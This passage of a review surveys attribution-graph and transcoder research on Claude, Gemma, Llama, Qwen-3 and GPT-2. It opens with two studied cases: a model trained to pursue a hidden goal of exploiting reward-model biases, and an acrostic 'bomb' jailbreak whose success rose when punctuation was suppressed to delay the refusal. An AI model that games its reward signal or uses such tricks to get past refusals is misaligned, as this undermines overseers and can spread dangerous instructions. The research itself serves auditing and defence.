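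According to the documents, the scoring systems gave higher scores to poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself, and to recipes that included chocolate. Suppressing the features related to these flaws reduced the probability that the model added such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The model also suggested chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Most of the support for that answer did not pass through these features, because training had also linked recipes to chocolate directly, but suppressing them still changed the answer to vegetables. The researchers knew the hidden goal in advance, which made the relevant features much easier to recognise.

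The other case was a jailbreak that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of the words in a phrase. Claude spelled out the word and began to give instructions, then refused at the start of the next sentence. In the graph, separate features supply the letters but do not combine into a feature for bombs, so Claude had no internal representation of the word until it had written it. The refusal seemed to depend on features for the start of a new sentence, which suggested that a reply without punctuation might delay it. The researchers tested this prediction with an ordinary prompt that told Claude not to use punctuation. The jailbreak became somewhat more effective, which helped confirm what the graph had suggested.

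### The first results from open models

Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library on 29 May 2025 in collaboration with Decode Research, which develops Neuronpedia. The release let outsiders try the method on open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the library's developers had already used it to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

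Anyone could type a prompt into Neuronpedia and get a graph for Gemma 2 2B in a few seconds. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June, according to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025). Neuronpedia also improved its automatic labels for features that promote a particular next token. One feature had the label "citation numbers", but the text that activated it most strongly always came just before the number 8. The new method takes the following token into account and labels the feature "say 8".

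In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint post, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. They report that the new implementations reproduced many of the original findings, though the behaviours were often less interesting because the models were smaller. Some graphs had so many error nodes that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

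The clearest confirmation comes from the question about Dallas. Gemma 2 2B first activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", and also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin, as Claude did. Lin (2025) describes interventions on this circuit in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Suppressing the "capital" step changed the answer to "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" step changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a feature for California changed it to "Sacramento". Birardi and Paulo's swaps between pairs of states show that the result isn't limited to one prompt.

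Other results had no close counterpart in the work on Claude. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied how Llama 3.2 1B continues ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The file may be what the suspect changed or the subject of a new clause, as in "Because the suspect changed the file was discarded". They found features for the ends of clauses and the subjects of sentences, and intervening on these features changed how the model continued the fragment.

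In rhyme and acronym tasks, the researchers found features for the letters in a word, but these often matched the required pattern only roughly. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", as well as "-ent". The joint post does not establish whether a model combines several rough rules in this way or the transcoder split one accurate rule into pieces.

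### Which transcoders give the best graphs

The five organisations also compared types of transcoder, mainly on GPT-2 small. They trained each transcoder on 100 million tokens and built graphs for 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters. The difference was not dramatic, but it supports Anthropic's choice to use the cross-layer type.

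Skip transcoders gave mixed results, although EleutherAI researchers had expected them to produce better circuits than plain transcoders. On GPT-2, they had lower reconstruction error than plain transcoders, but their graphs were no better. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the skip path also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had an advantage over plain ones, but it was smaller than that of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

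Making the replacement model's predictions more accurate did not help either. The researchers fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders to bring the replacement model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's. The KL divergence between them fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, which measures how much of the computation passes through interpretable features, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

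They also found that training a transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as they wanted in the end, and then pruning the graph, gave a better small graph than using the sparsest transcoder. Pruning can take the prompt into account, whereas a sparsity penalty is applied during training, before it is known which features a particular answer will need.

### A known mechanism in GPT-2

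In 2023, Hanna and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism for the greater-than task. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests whether a CLT leads to the same account. The researchers trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small. An average of 79 features were active per token, and the replacement model reached a token accuracy of 59%.

Researchers built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely completions. They then varied the first year and calculated how much each feature would raise or lower the score of every possible second year.

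Many of the features were consistent with the earlier account. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promoted numbers above 12 and suppressed lower ones. In ordinary text, it was most active just before later years in passages with many dates, including one in Roman numerals. Another influential feature also responded to prices, percentages and measurements, so it seemed to represent larger numbers in general.

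But the features divided up the task differently from the neurons that Hanna and colleagues had studied. Those neurons adjust to the first year, promoting only the years after it. The CLT's strongest feature for "18" promoted much the same numbers whatever the first year was, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Other features contributed only for a few first years, such as one for years between 1706 and 1714 and another for 1711 alone. Some did not suit the task, including one that favoured small numbers and another that promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, this last feature was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites more generally.

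Goodfire points out that the choice of prompt may explain part of the difference. The researchers selected features using a single year, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. But Dunefsky and colleagues used all 100 first years and still found features with limited ranges. Training for sparsity probably encourages limited ranges, because a transcoder can activate fewer features on each prompt if each feature handles a narrow set of cases.

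The replication does not show that GPT-2 itself uses these features, because Goodfire calculated each feature's direct contribution to the output but did not test the features with interventions. For several features, the calculated contributions did not match the text that activated them most strongly.

### Planning in models of different sizes

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used per-layer transcoders to study whether five Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, also plan ahead, as Claude did in the rabbit couplet. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word and that representation has two effects. It must cause the model to produce the word, which they call forward planning, and to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning.

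The second condition excludes cases where the model only prepares a word early. For example, a model might already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". This could help it produce "Austin" later, but it would not count as planning under this definition, because the model would write "is" next whether or not it had represented "Austin".

Their simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" if it is going to say "accountant". All five models were good at choosing "a", the more common article. The two smallest never chose "an". The models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters sometimes did, and the largest chose it in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

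In the graphs, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero in cases the models had got right, which made a correct "an" less likely. They multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, which made a correct "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because a model can choose the more common article without a plan. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not improve performance.

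To check whether the "accountant" features promoted "an" directly, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passed through other features, probably those that promote the article. Even the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters had planning features that worked when amplified. When these models wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly chose "an".

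The results for couplets were less like those for Claude. Hanna and Ameisen used 985 opening lines written by a larger Qwen-3 model. The model with 14 billion parameters completed about 60% with an exact rhyme. The graphs usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line. Features for the rhyming sound then became active in the second line and promoted a suitable word.

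To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line and added features for a different rhyme. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of forward planning, given that the model normally rhymed only 60% of the time.

The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme. To test whether these words made the new rhyme easier to reach, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines, and had the model complete each one while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered lines were no better suited to it, and the researchers found no strong evidence of backward planning.

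Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, seemed to build its line around "rabbit". Claude may be better at planning, but the experiments also differed. The features in Claude stood for whole words, while those in Qwen-3 mostly stood for sounds, which give a model less to build a line around. The test for backward planning in Qwen-3 was also stricter, and Lindsey and colleagues did not run it on Claude.

The larger Qwen-3 models may plan over shorter distances. In a few couplets, researchers found features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night". When they added such features while the models continued ordinary stories, the models often wrote the word, and larger ones sometimes wrote a short phrase to fit it, such as "in the night". The effect depended heavily on the strength of the intervention.

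On this evidence, open models can plan a word ahead, and larger ones do it better, but no one has yet reproduced Claude's longer-range planning in Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen could not test Qwen-3 for the backward calculation from a user's hint seen in Claude, because the models they traced struggle with tasks that complex.

### Circuits that combine images and text

Gemma 3 can take images as well as text. An image encoder turns each image into 256 vectors, which the language model processes along with the text tokens. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for each of the 34 MLP layers in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. They used 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 images with questions and answers. The transcoders kept 48 features active per token.

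Image features are harder to label than text features, because an image token does not correspond to a readable word. Yang and colleagues therefore traced attention through the last layers of the image encoder to estimate which part of the picture each image token represented. They then grouped the features in each graph by hand.

They report that features combining visual and semantic information appear only in the higher layers, and that visually similar features tend to be active together. Their case studies include arithmetic with images, a hallucination about six fingers, and an association between Mars and the space shuttle. They also tested whether moving parts of one circuit into another moved the behaviour too.

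These experiments are weaker evidence than those on Claude. Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on the model with its MLPs replaced by transcoders and judged the changes in its output by inspection. The results show that the features affect the replacement model, but the original Gemma 3 might respond differently. *DifFRACT* also applies transcoders to an image generator, the diffusion transformer FLUX.1.

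### The cost of a cross-layer transcoder

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents software that makes CLTs more practical for academic groups. The team used it to train a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, or about a million in total. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

This CLT has about 20 billion weights, compared with roughly one billion in the model it explains, so the software splits the CLT's features among the processors. The software also compresses the stored activations, which introduces some rounding error but in this case reduced them from about 20 terabytes to 4.

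For GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, similar to those of earlier implementations. They describe their software, CLT-Forge, as the first open-source implementation for training CLTs on a model of this size, but Lin had announced open CLTs for both Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B in August 2025, together with a training library from EleutherAI. CLT-Forge's more convincing contribution is to combine training, automatic labelling, graphs and interventions in one package.

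Open CLTs are still far behind Anthropic's in size and training data. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 30 times as many features as this one for Llama and was trained on more than 50 times as many tokens. More efficient software reduces the resources needed for training, but it does not settle which objective to train on. Draye and colleagues tried optimising the replacement score directly instead of reconstruction error, and found the results unstable and noisy.

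## What attribution graphs leave out or get wrong

An attribution graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how they are computed, even if the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) used to build it reproduces every MLP output exactly. Real CLTs also make reconstruction errors, which appear in the graph as nodes with no interpretation. A CLT with no errors could still compute the right outputs in a different way than the model does. Researchers have proposed remedies for all three problems, but a remedy for one can make another worse.

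### Why a head attends where it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the original attribution graph, a strong edge runs from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to the output. The graph shows that the model said "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this gap makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

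An attention head scores pairs of tokens. One is the query, the token it is updating, and the other is the key, a token it may copy from. The head then turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1. The score itself is a simple product, $x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k$, of the two tokens' residual-stream vectors and a fixed matrix. Kamath and colleagues use SAEs to write both vectors as sums of features, and then multiply out:

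$$x_q^{T} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a'_j \,\big(d_i^{T} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the query, $a'_j$ the strength of feature $j$ at the key, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this a QK attribution.

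The table shows a small example with invented numbers, where the query is the second "Aunt" and the key is "Sally".

| Feature at the query | Key feature "first name" (strength 2) | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle" (strength 3) |
|---|---|---|
| "Title before a name" (strength 1) | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| "Aunt or uncle" (strength 2) | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 |

The four pairs contribute 4.3. If the bias and error terms add 0.7, the score for "Sally" is 5.0. If one other token scores 3.0 and the rest score very low, the head gives "Sally" about 88% of its weight. Without the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name, the score for "Sally" falls to 1.7 and its weight to about 21%.

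Kamath and colleagues made an edit of this kind in Claude. They chose the heads that did most to carry information between the two tokens, about 3% to 10% of all heads. In these heads, they suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only where the heads compute their attention scores. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The edit had to cover many heads, probably because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, editing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

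Several pairs of features can independently contribute to the same attention score. If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" at the query match features for "token after 'Mary'" at the key, and features for an aunt's or uncle's name match each other. Either pair alone would only partly explain why Claude says "Sue".

To use these scores in a graph, researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. This is difficult with transcoders, whose features may be many layers apart. If each layer has 16 heads, information can pass straight through the layer or go through one of the heads, which gives $17^{10}$, or about two trillion, routes through ten layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore build the graph from SAE features in adjacent layers, so that no edge passes through a chain of heads. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from feature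 $s$ to feature $t$ is then

$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^{T} O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\, A_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the features' directions, $O_h V_h$ is the matrix that determines what the head copies, and $A_h(p_s, p_t)$ is its attention weight between the two tokens. The disadvantage is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. Transcoders had solved exactly this problem.

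The most surprising result concerns how Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features on "banana" that fed into the answer varied somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the difference. Instead, different attention heads carried the information. One group attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another when they didn't. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one at the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that Claude first worked out the colour of a banana and then compared it with the one in the question, as they had expected. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

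A QK attribution explains a head's score for one token, but the head's weight on that token also depends on its scores for all the others. The method can compute those too, although a person still has to find the ones that matter. Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of a token's position, which must matter when a text mentions several aunts. A later analysis on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applies the method to a head that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The features represent the sound at the end of a line rather than a repeated word.

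Attention scores can also be explained using units other than dictionary features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for small, interpretable subspaces in which a close match between query and key produces a high score.

### Replacing attention with simpler heads

QK attributions still use the model's own heads, and a head may do several unrelated jobs or share one job with others. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this attention superposition. Their remedy, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), does for attention what a transcoder does for an MLP. It reads the input of an attention layer and learns to predict the output, using thousands of very simple heads. Each head reads one direction $w_v$ from the tokens so far and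 writes one direction to the current token $i$, with strength

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$. Only the heads with the largest strengths contribute to the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 in each layer, and 128 are active on each token.

In one example, He and colleagues gave Llama the prompt "36+62=". Three Lorsa heads carried information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. The researchers also compared automated explanation scores for Lorsa heads and SAE features in Pythia-160M. Lorsa heads scored significantly better in 6 of 24 comparisons and significantly worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

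Lorsa simplifies what an attention head copies more than which tokens it attends to. Reducing the number of dimensions used to compute attention scores made reconstruction much worse, so the researchers kept that number and saved parameters by having each group of 128 Lorsa heads in Llama share the same score calculation. A Lorsa head therefore has no attention pattern of its own, which makes it harder to interpret separately. Most of the heads were also inactive, which wasted much of the computation.

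He's group, OpenMOSS, has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026) that Neuronpedia could generate graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt. The graphs show transcoder features as circles and Lorsa heads as triangles. Selecting a triangle shows the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to that head's attention. Users can also browse individual heads on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* page.

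The replacement is "complete" here in that it covers both attention and MLPs, but it doesn't capture everything they do. Lorsa adds its own reconstruction errors to those of the transcoders. Kamath and colleagues had tried a similar replacement for attention layers, the multi-token transcoder, but set it aside because errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. The Qwen3 graphs may have less of this problem because Lorsa is designed differently, but they face the same risk.

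### How much of a graph runs through errors

The share of a graph's influence on the answer that starts at error nodes is 1 minus the replacement score. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) reported that this share averaged between 38% and 42% over 100 prompts for four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base. They excluded easy predictions by choosing prompts where the next token was rare and absent from the prompt, and where the model predicted it correctly but with a probability below about 82%.

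The completeness scores for the same graphs were higher, about 0.9, because they measure one step at a time, while errors accumulate along a path. Questions that take more steps to answer should therefore have a larger error share, even if the CLT reconstructs each step equally well.

Longer prompts also add error nodes, one for each token at each layer. Qwen3-8B-Base has 36 layers, so a 20-token prompt has 720 error nodes and a 500-token prompt has 18,000. Their total share need not grow in proportion, because attention heads may ignore most of the tokens. But if the model has to combine information from many places, there are more steps at which a path can lead back to an error. Zhuo and colleagues report averages over all their prompts, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

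Tracing stops at an error node. Kamath and colleagues ran into this with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. They found heads that attend to the option with "correct answer" features, and moving these features to another option changed Claude's choice. They then tried to trace how Claude had recognised 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war seemed to be involved, but the inputs from other tokens came through error nodes, so they could not follow the mechanism further.

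A graph with a large error share can still be good evidence that a particular path exists, especially if interventions confirm it, but it is much weaker evidence that no other path exists. For example, an auditor might find no features related to a user's hint in a graph, but the hint could have influenced the answer through the error nodes.

The scores also don't measure what a graph misses by freezing attention patterns. An edge through a head counts as explained even if nobody knows why the head attended to that token, so a graph could have a perfect score and still leave out the most important step.

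A different kind of dictionary may not recover what is missing. He et al. found that Lorsa and SAEs trained on the same attention layers tended to make large errors on the same tokens, and their errors pointed in related directions. This suggests that sparse dictionaries fail on some of the same parts of the computation, rather than at random.

### Shortcuts through a cross-layer transcoder

A CLT gives shorter paths than per-layer transcoders because its features can write to many layers. Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that training also rewards a CLT for skipping steps that the model really takes. They tested this on a tiny network whose weights they had set by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer makes the comparisons:

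$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

Either $e$ or $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 if they are equal. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with the other pair. The second layer computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Four first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which $i = 1$ and wrote the correct values to both layers. Another four handled the remaining inputs. Together, these features formed a lookup table from the inputs to the answer, whereas per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps of its computation.

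The difference matters when someone intervenes on the network. If $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, then $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If someone then sets $e$ to 0 between the layers, the network computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$. The CLT still predicts $i = 1$, because its active features read only the original inputs, which haven't changed.

The incentive comes from the tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used, which rises very little when an active feature writes to more layers. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and the product inside the tanh (the feature's strength times the joint length of its directions, times a constant) is 3, which gives a penalty of 0.995. Adding directions of the same length for three more layers doubles the joint length, because the square root of 4 is 2. The product becomes 6, but the penalty rises only to about 1. Using three separate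 features in those layers instead would add almost 3 to the penalty.

This shows that the incentive exists, but memorising the answers was unusually easy in the toy network because the CLT had twice as many features in its first layer as there were possible inputs. A language model receives far more combinations of inputs than any dictionary has features, so reusable middle steps are more valuable. One feature for Texas, for instance, can be used for every city in the state. The CLT for Claude did keep Texas as a separate step between Dallas and Austin. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may not be feasible in larger models.

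Their evidence from real models is suggestive. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders with matched training had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the answer in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in graphs from per-layer transcoders it built up steadily across layers. But the two Gemma dictionaries came from different teams, so other differences in training could have contributed to this result. Active features also aren't always concentrated in the first layer. In the comparable JumpReLU CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base, the number of active features peaked in layer 16 of 36.

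The most concrete case is Gemma's completion of the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, features that promote forms of "sell" combine with features that promote present-tense verbs in lists. These list features were also active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, so the completion looked like pure memorisation there.

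One commenter objected that this shows only that the CLT missed a feature in one case. Lange answered that the loss encourages the CLT to miss middle-layer features. The intervention shows that the verb features can affect Gemma's output, but not how much Gemma relied on them for the original licence. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT might be right here and that the per-layer transcoders might have added a step that Gemma doesn't take.

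Another commenter argued that faithfulness matters only when a wrong account of the circuit leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange called faithfulness a stronger requirement, because two models could use different methods and both multiply numbers correctly in every case. The difference in method may not matter to someone who only wants to predict answers, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the written reasoning matches the real computation. Shi and colleagues similarly distinguish showing that a component can substitute for part of a network from showing that it explains the network's computation.

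Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a vector, using two neurons per number. If the vector (2, −3) were very common in the training data, a transcoder could learn a single feature that responds to this vector and outputs (2, 3), so that it activates one feature instead of two. The output would be correct, but the network itself hasn't memorised this vector.

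Lange and colleagues suggest several remedies, none of which they had tested systematically. One is to limit each feature to a few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400 and make training much faster, but it would bring back some of the duplicate features that CLTs avoid. Lange and colleagues consider it more promising to add up the lengths of a feature's directions layer by layer instead of taking their joint length. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The tanh may be the reason, since in the earlier example the product would rise from 3 to 12 instead of 6, but the penalty would still be about 1. Penalizing every extra layer would require applying the tanh to each layer separately.

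### What Cross-Layer TopK changes

An ordinary TopK rule for a CLT keeps the same number of features in every layer, although some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. Zhuo and colleagues, mainly at ByteDance, instead rank a token's features from all layers together and keep the top 360. Suppose one layer's features score 5, 4 and 3, another's score 2, 1 and 0.5, and only four features can be kept. Keeping two per layer selects 5, 4, 2 and 1, whereas ranking across layers selects 5, 4, 3 and 2.

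The researchers compared four cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Qwen3-8B-Base, each with 32,768 features per layer. BatchTopK, which also shares the budget of active features across tokens, needs a fixed threshold after training.

| Sparsity rule | Active features per token, all layers | Variance left unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
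| Per-layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Most of the gain in reconstruction over JumpReLU comes from using TopK, since sharing the budget of active features across layers reduces unexplained variance by only about another half a percentage point. Sharing the budget has a clearer effect on the graphs, where the error share falls from about 42% to 38%. The JumpReLU CLT may not be a strong baseline, because it missed its target of 360 active features, 41% of its features were dead (against about 3% for the new method), and its training used a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's. It had the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction, probably because its graphs had more active features to carry influence. Replacement scores are therefore hard to compare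 unless the number of active features is the same.

Fixing the number of active features also simplifies the computation. On 128 GPUs, a training step took 0.36 seconds instead of 1.03. Doubling the number of features lowered the unexplained variance by about 11%, and doubling the number active on each token lowered it by about 9%.

Cross-Layer TopK does not remove the incentive to take shortcuts. It has no penalty on directions, and it ranks features by their readings multiplied by the joint length of their directions, so writing to more layers can help a feature stay active. Layer 3 averaged 13.8 active features although it was easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues connect to how little training discourages writing to later layers. The last layer averaged 0.9. The scores in their comparison measure how much influence passes through features, not whether those features follow the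 model's own steps.

### Changing the units, or the model itself

In 2025, Anthropic researchers proposed sparse mixtures of linear transforms as an alternative to transcoders. Each unit is a small matrix with a gate, and the replacement for an MLP is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_t g_t(x)\, U_t V_t\, x,$$

where the gate $g_t(x)$ is zero for most units on any one token. A transcoder feature always writes the same direction, but the output of a transform depends on what it reads. One transform could therefore perform the same operation on many different inputs, where a transcoder might need a separate feature for each. This could reduce the temptation to memorise individual cases.

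However, transforms are bigger and harder to describe than transcoder features. A transform of rank 8 has about eight times as many weights as a transcoder feature. To know what an active transform contributes, a researcher also has to study which inputs it maps to which outputs. A connection between two transforms is a matrix instead of a single number, which makes graphs harder to draw and read.

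OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, also from 2025, do not need a replacement model. Leo Gao and colleagues trained a language model with most of its weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. A circuit then consists of the model's own neurons and weights, with no error nodes and no second network that could compute the output differently. But this method requires training a new model, so it does not explain the models people already use. Sparsity also makes a model of a given size less capable, and graphics processors gain little speed from zeros scattered through a matrix.

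The sparse model on Neuronpedia was trained only on Python code, and Lin and colleagues warn that their work on displaying and labelling its parts is not yet fully validated. Its neurons still need interpreting. One neuron has its strongest positive activations on the keyword `for` and its strongest negative ones on the function `sorted`. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim are trying to interpret individual weights by setting each one to zero and recording where the model's predictions change. They aim to write a short program that predicts when a given weight matters.

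Researchers can also make a model sparser after training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies this to attention and compares the result with an ordinary GPT-2. On average, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs to account for 90% of the influence that attention carries between features. This method takes less training than starting from scratch, but the graphs describe the modified model, which may do some things differently from the original.
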